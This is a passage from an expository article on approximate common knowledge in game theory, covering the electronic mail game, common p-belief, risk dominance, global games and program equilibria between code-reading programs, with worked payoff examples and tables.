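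The original game unravels partly because a player who plays A leaves the other to bear the whole loss. Both players would do well under the same plan in that game too, with player 1 getting 1.80 on average and player 2 getting 1.92, compared with 1.2 when the game unravels. But if player 1 sees a count of 1, player 1 expects 0 from A and −0.63 from B, and so would rather drop the plan and let player 2 take the risk. Player 2 foresees this and plays A at count 1, which gives player 1 a reason to play A at count 2, and so on.

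Morris and Shin point out that the paradox also depends on the players being unable to commit. If they could bind themselves to the plan before exchanging messages, they could coordinate with high probability even though each cares only about their own losses. Each player privately choosing a strategy in advance and sticking to it wouldn't be enough, because player 1 could raise the average payoff from 1.80 to about 1.85 by choosing a strategy that plays A at count 1. Player 2 couldn't know which strategy player 1 had chosen.

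## How close to common knowledge is close enough?

The players in Rubinstein's game can coordinate on the risky action when they are limited to one message, but not when confirmations are unlimited, even though each confirmation that arrives adds a layer of knowledge. The number of layers is therefore a poor measure of how close they are to common knowledge. In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a different measure, which keeps the infinite list of layers but requires less than certainty at each one.

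### Common p-belief

A player p-believes something if they give it a probability of at least p. Something is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end. With p = 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

As with common knowledge, we can avoid the endless list. An event is p-evident if everyone p-believes it whenever it happens, just as everyone knows of a public event whenever it happens. Monderer and Samet showed that a fact is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event has happened and everyone p-believes the fact whenever that event happens.

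In the game with one message, the message has a 90% chance of arriving. Let F be the event that player 1's computer sends the message and it arrives. Whenever F happens, player 2 is certain of it, while player 1 knows only that the message was sent and so gives F a probability of 0.9. F is therefore 0.9-evident. Whenever F happens, both players also know that the state is b, so it is common 0.9-belief that the state is b. The 0.9 doesn't shrink from one layer of belief to the next, because every layer follows from the same event F.

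An agent can also compute the level of common belief without working through each layer of beliefs about beliefs. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for doing this when there are finitely many possibilities. The algorithm starts with the set of all possibilities and repeatedly removes those in which some player's belief is too weak, which makes the remaining set more evident. It stops when the set no longer fits what the agent has observed. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of possibilities.

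Monderer and Samet's main result is that common p-belief, with p close enough to 1, can replace common knowledge in games with finitely many players and actions. Morris and Shin's version covers strict equilibria, in which each player would do worse by switching. An equilibrium that is strict when the payoffs are common knowledge remains strict, for some p below 1, when they are only common p-belief. Equilibria in which a player is indifferent between actions may survive only approximately, with each player's payoff close to the best possible.

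The payoffs determine how large p has to be. Suppose the state is b and a player thinks the other will play B with probability q. Playing B is then worth Mq − L(1 − q), where M is the gain if both play B and L is the loss from playing B alone. Playing A is worth 0, so B is at least as good as A when q is at least L/(M + L). In the film game, with M = 2 and L = 3, this threshold is 0.6. Common 0.6-belief in state b is therefore enough for an equilibrium in which both play B, and the single message provides common 0.9-belief.

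### High counts and weak common belief

With unlimited confirmations, state b is never common p-belief for p above (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), where ε is the chance that a message gets lost. This bound is about 0.474 when ε is 0.1, and it stays below one half however reliable the messages are.

To prove this, suppose that some p-evident event F makes state b common p-belief. Take the lowest pair of counts at which F happens. It can't be (0, 0), because player 1 then knows that the state is a. So there is a pair with one message fewer, at which F doesn't happen, and one player can't tell the two pairs apart. As we saw, a player with a count of at least 1 gives the lower pair a probability of z = 1/(2 − ε), so that player gives F a probability of at most 1 − z = (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). F is therefore not p-evident if p is greater than (1 − ε)/(2 − ε).

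(If the lowest pair is (1, 0), the player in doubt is player 2, who has received nothing. That player gives F no more than this either, provided that ε is no greater than the prior probability of state a.)

The bound is exact. Let F be the event that at least one message arrives. The least confident player is then player 1 at count 1, who gives F a probability of exactly (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). State b is common belief at that level as soon as the first message arrives, and no later message raises it:

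| What happens, with ε = 0.1 | Order of mutual knowledge that the state is b | Highest p for which this is common p-belief |
|---|---|---|
| One message allowed, and it arrives | 1 | 0.9 |
| No limit, counts of 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.474 |
| No limit, counts of 2 and 2 | 3 | 0.474 |
| No limit, counts of 17 and 17 | 33 | 0.474 |

At counts of 17 and 17, the players have very deep knowledge but weak common belief. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that coordination still fails with more realistic message timing, and with more than two players who meet in public but never all at once.

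More information can reduce common belief. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, compares two players who learn nothing with two who each privately learn a count like those in the electronic mail game. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 0.99. If neither player learns anything, both give it 0.99, and both know this, so the event is common 0.99-belief. If each player learns a count, the event may never be common p-belief for any p of one half or more.

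### When the risky action survives

The players need common belief of at least L/(M + L) to coordinate on B, and the emails provide at most (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). So an equilibrium in which they coordinate on B exists if L is less than (1 − ε)M, and doesn't exist if L is greater.

Both halves follow from a theorem that Morris proves for games in which some players are certain to play safe in some states. If each player plays the risky action whenever there is enough common belief to support it, neither has a reason to switch. No reasonable strategy takes the risk more often than that. (The film game needs the same proviso as before, that player 1 plays A in state a.)

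With M = 2 and ε = 0.1, the dividing line is L = 1.8:

| | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the other playing B that makes B worthwhile | 0.333 | 0.6 |
| Highest common belief in state b | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Most that player 1 can expect from B at count 1 | 0.42 | −0.63 |
| Is there an equilibrium that coordinates on B? | Yes | No |
| Is always playing A an equilibrium? | Yes | Yes |

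When L is 1, player 1 can play B whenever the state is b, and player 2 can play B whenever at least one message has arrived. In state b, they both play B 90% of the time, and player 1 plays B alone the other 10%. If no confirmation comes back, player 1 still doubts that the first message arrived, but the loss from playing B alone is now small enough to accept that risk.

So Rubinstein's result depends on his assumption that L is greater than M. Unreliable confirmations alone don't make the game unravel. But a small L doesn't guarantee coordination, because always playing A is an equilibrium whether L is 1 or 3.

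As ε approaches 0, the condition becomes L < M, which is the condition for both playing B to be the *risk-dominant* equilibrium of the game in state b. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance to choose between equilibria when players don't know which one to expect. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which both players take the action that is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action.

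van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, illustrate the idea with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, but lose $90,000 if they decline. Both accepting is the better equilibrium for both of you. But to accept, you must be at least 90% sure that the other person will, and they suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking it over. Declining is risk-dominant here because the lone loss is larger than the joint gain.

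Risk dominance also explains why coordination was possible when both players shared the loss from a lone B. B is then worthwhile once the probability that the other player chooses B exceeds L/(M + 2L), which is always below one half. With M = 2 and L = 3, this threshold is 0.375, and the emails provide a probability of 0.474.

### Small doubts about the payoffs

One half is also the threshold in games without messages. In a *global game*, each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) proved that in games with two players and two actions, the players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero.

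To see why, suppose the joint gain is θ and the lone loss is 1 − θ. If θ is below 0, A is better whatever the other player does, and if θ is above 1, B is better. For θ between 0 and 1, both playing A and both playing B would be equilibria if θ were common knowledge. But each player has only a private reading of θ, and thinks the other's reading is about equally likely to be higher or lower.

Players choose A at readings clearly below 0. Suppose we have shown that they choose A at all readings below some number x. A player whose reading is x then gives at least a 50% probability to the other choosing A, so B is worth at most about x − 0.5. If x is below 0.5, the player chooses A at x too, and we can raise x a little. We can repeat this until x reaches 0.5, where the joint gain equals the lone loss. The same argument works downwards from 1, above which players are sure to choose B. Players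 therefore choose A when their readings are below 0.5 and B when they are above it. Lectures on MIT OpenCourseWare give the same cut-off.

This conclusion is stronger than the one in the electronic mail game. In that game, both equilibria survive when L is small, because no count makes B the better action regardless of what the other player does. In the global game, the unravelling starts from both ends and leaves only one outcome. But with more than two players, van Damme and Carlsson found that small payoff errors and Harsanyi and Selten's definition of risk dominance generally select different equilibria.

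Private readings have the same effect on common belief as unlimited confirmations. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) gives an example in which two people each observe a point on a circle, and the points are always close together. If the points always coincide, their location is common p-belief for every p. But if there is even a tiny gap between them, the two people can't have common p-belief, for any p above one half, that the points lie outside a particular stretch of the circle, as long as the gap is small compared with that stretch.

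Global games involve one kind of doubt, whereas Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, asked which equilibria survive every kind. They call an equilibrium robust if similar behaviour remains an equilibrium in every game whose payoffs are almost always the original ones, whatever the players' information about the exceptions. In almost all games with two players and two actions, exactly one equilibrium is robust. If the game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, as the game in state b does, the risk-dominant one is robust.

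The reason is a surprising link between how likely something is and how much common belief there can be in it. For two players and any p below one half, an event with probability 1 − δ is common p-belief with probability at least

1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p),

provided that each player knows whether their own part of the event has happened. In the game with shared losses, p is 0.375 and the fraction is 2.5. If state b has a prior probability of 0.99, it is therefore common 0.375-belief at least 97.5% of the time, under any system of messages whatsoever. For p of one half or more there is no such guarantee, and the electronic mail game shows how badly things can go. An event that is almost certain to happen may never be common p-belief at all.

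The guarantee also requires the players to have the same prior probabilities. Kajii and Morris give an example in which two players with different priors both consider an event almost certain, yet it is never common p-belief, even for quite small p. With more players, p has to be smaller, because the players' required levels of belief must add up to less than 1.

In larger games there may be no robust equilibrium. In one of Kajii and Morris's examples, three players sit in a circle, and each chooses heads, tails or a safe option worth 1/4. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 if the neighbour on their left chooses the opposite face, −1 if that neighbour chooses the same face, and 0 if that neighbour plays safe. The only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe. But suppose there is a tiny chance that two of the players have special reasons to choose a particular face. A player who thinks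 their left-hand neighbour may be in that position chooses the opposite face, which gives the neighbour on their right a reason to choose a face too, and so on. As a result, nobody ever plays safe, although the payoffs are almost always the original ones.

These failures occur only with a long chain of possibilities. Kajii and Morris show that every strict equilibrium is robust if the number of possibilities has a fixed limit, or if the players' information about the payoffs is independent. With a limit of 20 messages, for example, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the chance of coordination in state b from 12% to 98%. If the number of messages is unlimited, reducing ε just lengthens the chain.

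### Two ways to be nearly certain

Robustness requires the payoffs to be the original ones almost always, which rules out large doubts from the start. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that almost any outcome is possible if we instead consider only what a player believes when choosing, and ignore how likely those beliefs were to arise.

An action is *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some belief about the other players, who are themselves choosing best responses to some beliefs, and so on. In state b, both A and B are rationalizable. Weinstein and Yildiz showed that a small change to a player's beliefs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. The beliefs can stay nearly the same up to any order we choose, say the thousandth, and change substantially only at higher orders. The result assumes that, for each action, some conceivable payoffs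 would make it the best choice regardless of what others do.

Higher-order doubt doesn't always favour the safe action or the risk-dominant one. Suppose M = 2 and L = 3 again, but state a at the bottom of the chain is replaced with a state in which player 1 is sure to play B. Suppose also that each player who is unsure between two neighbouring rows assigns 70% probability to the lower one. The player just above the bottom then expects B to be worth at least 2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.5, and so plays B. The same reasoning applies to each player further up the chain. Even a thousand rows up, where both players have many levels of knowledge that the payoffs are the usual ones, B is the only reasonable choice, although A is risk-dominant.

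This doesn't contradict Kajii and Morris. For players with a common prior to assign 70% probability to the lower row every time, each row must be only 3/7 as likely as the one below it. The bottom row then has a prior probability of 4/7, so the special payoffs are not rare. For the bottom row to be rare, neighbouring rows must be almost equally likely, and a player can't be much more than 50% sure of being in the lower one. That level of confidence is enough to spread the risk-dominant action up the chain, but not the other action.

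Whether two sets of beliefs are close therefore depends on how we measure the distance between them. If we compare them one order at a time, the electronic mail game approaches common knowledge as ε shrinks, because in state b any given order of mutual knowledge becomes almost certain. But the payoffs in state b are common p-belief only for p up to about 1/2, however small ε is, so by that measure the game stays far from common knowledge. Kajii and Morris conclude that the second measure is the right one for deciding whether all the equilibria of the original game survive. For them all to survive, the payoffs must, with high probability, be common p-belief with p close to 1.

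Even the exact wording of the layers matters. Common p-belief requires that *both* players p-believe that *both* p-believe something. What Morris calls iterated p-belief requires instead that player 1 p-believes it, that player 1 p-believes that player 2 p-believes it, that player 1 p-believes that player 2 p-believes that player 1 p-believes it, and so on, and likewise starting with player 2. The two are equivalent when p is 1, but when p is below 1, iterated p-belief can be much weaker, because a player can be two-thirds sure of each of two things and only one-third sure of both.

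Morris constructs a game with a gain of 9 for taking the risky action together and a loss of 10 for taking it alone. Nobody ever takes it, although the payoffs are nearly always iterated p-belief for p as close to 1 as we like. His construction is unrealistic because it uses about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ possible states to get iterated 0.999-belief without common 0.501-belief, though he proves only that at least nine states are necessary.

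Morris and Shin show that common p-belief may not be enough when players choose from a continuous range of actions. In their example, two friends want to meet somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. Both prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, but they care most about choosing the same spot. One friend sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong with a small probability ε.

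When it is dry, the first friend does best to stand at a weighted average of the other's two possible spots, with weight 1 − ε on the dry-forecast spot and ε on the wet-forecast one. When it is wet, the weights swap. The gap between the first friend's dry and wet spots is therefore 1 − 2ε times the gap between the second friend's. By the same reasoning, the second friend's gap is 1 − 2ε times the first's. For any positive ε, both gaps must then be zero, so the friends go to the same place whatever the weather. If they had only two places to choose from, an accurate enough forecast would let them base their choice on the weather.

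### Neighbours in a network

Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, found that an agent's position in a network can play the same role as a message count. In their model, each agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action pays off only if the state is favourable and all of the agent's neighbours choose it too. Each agent's private signal about the state is correct with some probability, say 80%. Before choosing, each agent learns the signals of everyone within distance r. If r is large, every agent is almost certain of the state.

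Suppose the agents stand in an endless line and r is 100. Each agent sees 201 signals, 200 of which its neighbour also sees. If the loss from taking the risk alone is more than four times the gain from taking it together, agents need to be more than 80% sure that their neighbours will join them. In that case, even though neighbours see nearly the same signals, nobody ever takes the risk, however large r is.

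The proof starts with an agent far down the line who might have seen so many unfavourable signals that playing safe is the only sensible choice. A neighbour who has seen all but one of those signals gives at least a 20% probability to the missing signal putting the first agent in that position, and so plays safe too. The next agent along can't be more than 80% confident that this neighbour isn't in that position, and so on. After enough steps, the argument reaches an agent who has seen only favourable signals and who also plays safe.

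On a two-dimensional grid, by contrast, the agents can coordinate with high probability when r is large enough, however large the lone loss is compared with the joint gain. This is possible because a neighbour sees many signals that the agent doesn't. With r = 100, each agent sees 20,201 signals, and a neighbour sees 201 others. Although the agent can't predict any one of those 201 with more than 80% confidence, it can be very confident that, in the favourable state, roughly 80% of them are favourable. In the equilibrium that Rospuskova and colleagues construct, an agent takes the risk only if it sees plenty of favourable signals in every large region that some group of agents might all be able to see. The condition applies to every such region because, even when favourable signals are plentiful overall, a neighbour might see mainly the part where they are scarce.

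## Must each program know that the other has read it?

In the electronic mail game, each player has to guess what the other will do, and the other's choice depends on a similar guess, so a doubt at any layer of knowledge can matter. Many other tasks need only one or two layers.

Game theorists used to assume that players in an equilibrium have common knowledge of the game, or even of the equilibrium. Robert Aumann wrote in 1987 that the analysis would be incoherent without common knowledge of the model. Aumann and Brandenburger withdrew that claim in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), after working out how little players need to know for their choices to form an equilibrium.

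### What players in an equilibrium need to know

If each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what everyone else will do, then each player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, so the choices form an equilibrium. Nobody has to know that anyone else knows anything, or even that the others are rational.

Aumann and Brandenburger give an example with two players, Rowena and Colin. They get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if they choose differently. Both choose low, and each knows that the other will. But Rowena thinks there is a 50% chance that Colin considers her two actions equally likely. If he did, he would expect 1 from high and only 0.5 from low, so choosing low would be irrational. Their choices are therefore in equilibrium even though Rowena doesn't know that Colin is rational or that he knows her choice.

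One layer of knowledge is likewise enough for two designers who both submit the match program. If each knows what the other is submitting, each is making a best reply.

Players who are unsure what the other will do need to know a little more. A player's *conjecture* is the set of probabilities they assign to the other's actions. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that if each of two players knows the other's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that the other is rational, then the conjectures form an equilibrium. Suppose the players are Rowena and Colin. Colin knows Rowena's payoffs, what she expects of him and that she is rational, so every action he thinks she might choose must be a best reply to what she expects. The same is true of the actions she thinks he might choose. The two conjectures, read as randomised strategies, are therefore best replies to each other.

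These conditions require only one layer of knowledge, but Polak (1997), in *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality*, showed that they imply common knowledge of rationality in games of complete information, where no player is uncertain about the payoffs.

For two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, assume that each player is rational, but not that either knows the other is. They also assume that both players understand that plausible actions stay plausible when the players discard implausible ones. In almost all such games, these conditions pick out exactly the actions that players use in equilibrium. In coordination games they leave several possibilities, and only a convention can settle which one the players choose. Designers choosing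 between two versions of the match program would still need such a convention.

With three or more players who are unsure of each other's actions, one layer is not enough. Aumann and Brandenburger's result then requires everyone's conjectures to be common knowledge. It also requires a common prior, meaning that the players' probabilities differ only because their information does. One reason for these requirements is that two players may otherwise disagree about what a third will do, but without them the result can fail even when the players agree.

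In one of their examples, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena wins if the choices match, and Colin wins if they differ. A third player, Matt, can take a safe 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if the choices match and nothing if they differ. In equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each choose heads half the time, independently. The bet is then worth 1.5 on average, so Matt takes the safe 2.

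Rowena and Colin could now be in any of several rooms. They know which one, but Matt doesn't. He knows only that either they are in one particular room and their choices match, or they are in another and their choices differ. The match is three times as likely, so the bet is worth 2.25 to Matt, and he takes it. All three players know each other's conjectures, and they agree that Rowena and Colin are each 50% likely to choose heads. Yet Matt would never bet in equilibrium. With more rooms, the conjectures can be mutual knowledge of any finite order, and Matt still bets.

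*A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) reports that Barelli (2009), Hellman (2013), and Bach and Tsakas (2014) later got the same results from somewhat weaker forms of common knowledge. The difficulty arises only when players are unsure what the others will do, so three designers who each know what the other two are submitting still need only one layer of knowledge.

### Knowing that the other player knows

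Some tasks need exactly two layers. Sierra Miranda and Studer find an example in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players build stacks in ascending order. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and players may give only a few hints.

Suppose Ann sees that Bea holds a 1 and Cal holds a 2. Ann could tell Bea about the 1, and Bea would play it, but telling Cal about the 2 can get both cards played. If Bea knows that Ann gives Cal this hint only when Bea holds a 1, Bea can work out that she has one and play it, and Cal can then play the 2.

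The hint works only if Bea knows Ann's strategy, and Ann can be sure it will work only if she knows that Bea knows the strategy. If Bea knows it but Ann can't tell whether she does, the hint would still work, but Ann would be taking a chance by giving it. She is in much the same position as a program that has read the other's code but can't tell whether the other has read its own.

Sierra Miranda and Studer's second example requires common knowledge. Two agents start with different numbers, 0 and 1, tell each other what they have, and must then agree on one of the two. The first agent picks the smaller number but doesn't announce its choice. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the choice is common knowledge if and only if the first agent's strategy is. If the second agent doesn't know the strategy, it can't know the choice. If the first agent doesn't know that the second knows the strategy,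 it can't know that the second knows the choice. Likewise, any further level of knowledge that is missing for the strategy is also missing for the choice.

This result depends largely on their definition of agreement, under which two agents agree on a number only if it is common knowledge between them. If both agents only had to output the same number, they could each take the smaller one, and neither would need to know anything about the other's strategy.

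More generally, Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the truth of a statement with n nested "knows" never depends on more than n + 1 layers of knowledge about strategies. A task can therefore require common knowledge of strategies only if we need infinitely many nested "knows" to define success. Two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma succeed if both cooperate, which we can say without mentioning knowledge.

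### What happens when a reading fails

We can calculate from the definitions how much doubt two match programs can tolerate. Suppose each program independently fails to read the other's code with probability ε. A program that fails detects this and takes a fallback action.

Let the fallback action be to defect. The match program now cooperates if it reads a text identical to its own, and defects if it reads a different text or nothing. If both designers submit this program, each copy cooperates with probability 1 − ε. With the payoffs we have been using for the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Each player therefore earns, on average,

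3(1 − ε) − (1 − ε) = 2(1 − ε).

If ε is 0.1, there is an 81% chance that both programs cooperate, an 18% chance that only one does, and a 1% chance that neither does. Each program earns 1.8 on average.

If one designer submits a different program, the match program defects against it whether or not the reading succeeds, so the new program still can't earn more than 0. Two match programs are therefore in equilibrium for every ε below 1.

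Neither program ever knows that the other has read it, because it receives the same input either way. When both readings succeed, each program knows that both designers submitted the match program. This is mutual knowledge of order 1, and it can never reach order 2. (It is also common (1 − ε)-belief, as in the film game with a single message.)

If the fallback action is to cooperate, two match programs always cooperate and each earn 2, however often their readings fail. But a program that always defects earns 3 whenever the match program fails to read it, or 3ε on average. The match programs are in equilibrium only if 3ε is at most 2, so ε can be at most 2/3.

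A match program might also mistake different code for its own, for example if it compares short summaries of the files instead of the full text. Let δ be the probability of this mistake. If the fallback is defection, a program that always defects earns 3δ against the match program, so equilibrium requires 3δ to be at most 2(1 − ε).

| | Fallback: defect | Fallback: cooperate | Fallback: defect, with mistaken matches |
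|---|---|---|---|
| Two match programs earn | 2(1 − ε) | 2 | 2(1 − ε) |
| Any other program earns at most | 0 | 3ε | 3δ |
| They are in equilibrium if | ε < 1 | ε ≤ 2/3 | 3δ ≤ 2(1 − ε) |
| With ε = 0.1 | yes | yes | yes, if δ ≤ 0.6 |

The conditions in the table all depend on how well the match program distinguishes copies of itself from other programs. Suppose it cooperates with a copy with probability c and with any other program with probability d. Two match programs then each earn 2c on average, while a program that always defects earns 3d against one. The match programs are in equilibrium as long as d is no more than two-thirds of c.

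The designers still have to choose the same fallback, because it is part of the program's text. A match program that falls back on defection doesn't match one that falls back on cooperation, so the two defect whenever they read each other.

### Failures that come together

The two readings may not fail independently. Two copies of a program use the same routine to read the same text, so a fault in that routine would make both readings fail. At the other extreme, an unreliable link might deliver only one of the two files each time. Suppose each reading fails half the time, and a program defects when its reading fails. The table compares the original payoffs with a harsher version, in which a player who cooperates alone loses 5 instead of 1.

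| How the readings fail | When a program cooperates, chance that the other does too | Average payoff if cooperating alone costs 1 | Average payoff if cooperating alone costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed or both fail | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Independently | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 0% | 1 | −1 |

If the readings always succeed or fail together, a program that has read the other's code knows that the other has read its own. The programs then have common knowledge of a successful reading. If exactly one reading succeeds, a program that cooperates can be certain that the other is defecting.

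With the original payoffs, this makes no difference to the designers. When exactly one reading succeeds, each player gets 3 half the time and −1 the other half, averaging 1. A designer who submitted a different program would get at most 0, so the match programs are in equilibrium even though they never both cooperate.

In the harsher game, a player who cooperates alone loses more than the other player gains, so it matters whether the programs cooperate at the same time. The match programs are no longer in equilibrium if exactly one reading always succeeds. If the readings fail independently, they are in equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/2. So the match programs tolerate any ε below 1 under the original payoffs, but not in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

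### Why the doubt does not spread

The chain of guesses in the electronic mail game doesn't arise here, because a program that has read the other's code knows how the other chooses. Suppose program A reads B's code and finds the match program. A then knows that B cooperates if it has read A's text and defects if it hasn't, whatever B believes about A. To predict what B will do, A therefore needs only the probability that B has read A's text. A can ignore any doubt B has about whether A has read B's text, and anything B thinks about A's doubts.

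If A can't read B's code, it takes its fallback action whatever B's rule is. The regress could return if B cooperated only after predicting that A would cooperate, because A would then have to work out what B expected it to do.

### When is the match program worth submitting?

In the calculation so far, we assumed that each designer expects the other to submit the match program. But a designer can have good reason to submit it even if few others do.

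Let r be the probability that the match program, with defection as its fallback, succeeds in reading its opponent, and let s be the probability that an opponent running the match program succeeds in reading it. Against such an opponent, the match program earns 3s − r on average, while a program that always defects earns 0. Since r is at most 1, the match program does at least as well as constant defection if s is at least 1/3.

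The match program defects against any opponent running a different program, so it earns the same as constant defection unless the opponent treats the two texts differently. The share of opponents running the match program therefore affects only the size of its advantage over constant defection. If r and s are both 0.9, the advantage is 1.8 when every opponent runs the match program and 0.018 when one in a hundred does.

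Here s has to be at least 1/3 to cover the worst case, in which the program always reads its opponent and so always cooperates with a match program. Two match programs are in equilibrium for every ε below 1, because a program that rarely reads its opponents also rarely cooperates alone. If both readings fail equally often, r equals s, and 3s − r is 2s, which is positive however small s is.

The threshold is L/(M + L), as in the film game, but the lone loss here is 1 instead of 3. With a lone loss of 3, the threshold would be 0.6. The players in the film game needed *common* belief of at least 0.6, which even unlimited confirmations couldn't give them. The designer of a match program needs only an ordinary belief that a match program on the other side will read the file with a probability of at least 0.6. If readings work 90% of the time, they easily meet this requirement.

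The probability s must be measured only among opponents that run the match program. Suppose one opponent in ten runs it, and those opponents read files successfully only 20% of the time, while the other nine succeed 95% of the time. A designer would then find that opponents read the program's code 87.5% of the time overall. But s is only 0.2, so a match program that always reads its opponents would lose 0.4 on average against other match programs, and constant defection would be better.

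### Choosing before the files are read

The designers in this example choose their programs before either program reads the other. At that point, submitting a different text changes what the other program reads and so may change what it does. Once the other program has read the file, its input is fixed. An agent that can still choose at that stage faces the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and does better by defecting.

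The same problem arises if a designer can later overrule the program. With ε at 0.1, a designer who secretly turned every "cooperate" into "defect" would earn 2.7 instead of 1.8, and if both designers did this, both would earn 0. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs may not have the authority to carry out the actions they select. Cooperation therefore requires some assurance from outside the program game that the code each side shows the other is the code that will determine its action. The other program can't detect an override, and undetectable deviations can also arise when a program doesn't see exactly which program it faces, as in the model of partial transparency by Duclaux and colleagues.

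### Players who might give themselves away

People can sometimes cooperate for similar reasons without exchanging programs. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, study players who suspect that others may notice a change in their plans. In their main example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward and being sued a large penalty, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But each firm must discuss the decision with its board, and the discussion may leak.

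Suppose each firm expects the other to cooperate, unless the other learns of a plan to sue, in which case it will sue too. Cooperating is then rational if the probability of a leak times the penalty is greater than the reward. If the reward is 1 and the penalty is 3, the game is the same Prisoner's Dilemma as before, with 2 subtracted from every payoff. The probability of a leak must then be above 1/3. These firms behave like match programs that fall back on cooperation. Such programs are in equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3, meaning each reads the other at least a third of the time.

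Halpern and Pass do without Tennenholtz's assumption that everyone knows everyone's programs. Each player in their model only has beliefs about what the others are doing and what they would do if the player switched to a different choice. A choice is rational if, given these beliefs, no switch would bring a higher expected payoff.

Unconstrained beliefs about what would happen after a switch can justify almost anything. Halpern and Pass therefore introduce *common counterfactual belief in rationality*. Under this condition, each player is rational and believes that the others would still be rational if that player switched strategies. Each also believes that the others would still believe this, and so on.

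The strategies that fit this assumption are those that survive repeated elimination. Each round removes any strategy whose highest possible payoff is less than the lowest possible payoff of some other strategy. The next round applies the same test to the strategies that remain, and the process ends when a round removes none.

For example, suppose two players each announce a whole number from 1 to 100. Both receive the smaller of the two numbers, and a player who announced the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 earns 1, whereas any higher number earns at least 1.5, so we can remove 1. Announcing 2 then earns at most 2, whereas any higher number earns at least 2.5, so we can remove 2. After 99 rounds only 100 is left. Each round uses one more layer of counterfactual belief, so the depth of these beliefs matters a great deal in this game.

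Programs can support other outcomes. Suppose both designers submit a program that announces 2 if it reads its own text and announces 1 otherwise. Each earns 2. A designer who submits anything else faces an announcement of 1 and earns at most 1.5, so the pair is in equilibrium. But no rational player would carry out the threat to announce 1, because any higher number is sure to earn more. Under common counterfactual belief in rationality, a player who considered switching to 3 would expect the other to announce at least 2. The switch would then earn at least 2.5, so the pair would no longer be in equilibrium.

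A program that nobody can overrule carries out its threat even when doing so hurts its designer. Halpern and Pass think this is why program equilibria support more outcomes than their own model does.

Ordinary common belief in rationality, without the counterfactual part, doesn't rule out such threats. Halpern and Pass prove that it allows every outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee themselves, the same outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can support. Adding layers of belief about how rational the players actually are doesn't restrict how they would respond to a switch.

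In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the match program's only threat is to defect, which a rational player might well do. Cooperation also survives the elimination process, because cooperating can earn as much as 2 and defecting as little as 0. So the match program's cooperation passes this stricter test.

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, makes the still stronger assumption that the players are rational and know each other's strategies in every possible world, including those in which one of them chose differently. Fourny points out that program equilibrium assumes less, because it doesn't require the programs to be transparent to each other in all of these worlds.

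Under Fourny's assumption, mutual cooperation is the only possible outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player can guarantee a payoff of 0 by defecting, so neither would cooperate while the other defects. Once the players know this, they know that cooperating would bring a payoff of 2, which rules out mutual defection. Other games may have no outcome that fits the assumption. Fourny tried about 12 million games with two players and three actions each, and about 9 million of them had such an outcome.

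## When does doubt about visibility destroy cooperation?

The match program never has to predict what the other program will do, but a *cautious program* does, because it cooperates only if it assigns a probability of at least α to the other program cooperating in this encounter. Duclaux and colleagues, who call α the caution parameter, apply it to doubt about which program the other player submitted, but it can also apply to doubt about what the other program has received. Suppose each of two cautious programs knows the other's rule once it has read the other's code, but neither can observe what the other has received. This is enough for cooperation to unravel as it does in the electronic mail game.

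### A game with read receipts

Two cautious programs are about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their codes may be sealed, in which case neither program receives anything. If the codes are open, program 2's code is sure to reach program 1. Program 1's computer then sends a receipt with program 1's code attached. If this arrives, program 2's computer sends a receipt for it, program 1's computer sends a receipt for that receipt, and so on. Each receipt gets lost with probability ε, here 0.1, and the exchange stops at the first loss.

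A program's count is the number of items it has received, including the other program's code. Each program sees only its own count. A program with a count of 0 has not read the other's code, so it takes its fallback action and defects.

If the codes are sealed, both counts are 0. If they are open, the counts are (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), or a later pair in this sequence, with program 1's count first. The electronic mail game has the same sequence, so a program with a count of at least 1 again assigns probability z = 1/(2 − ε), or 0.526, to the lower of the other program's two possible counts.

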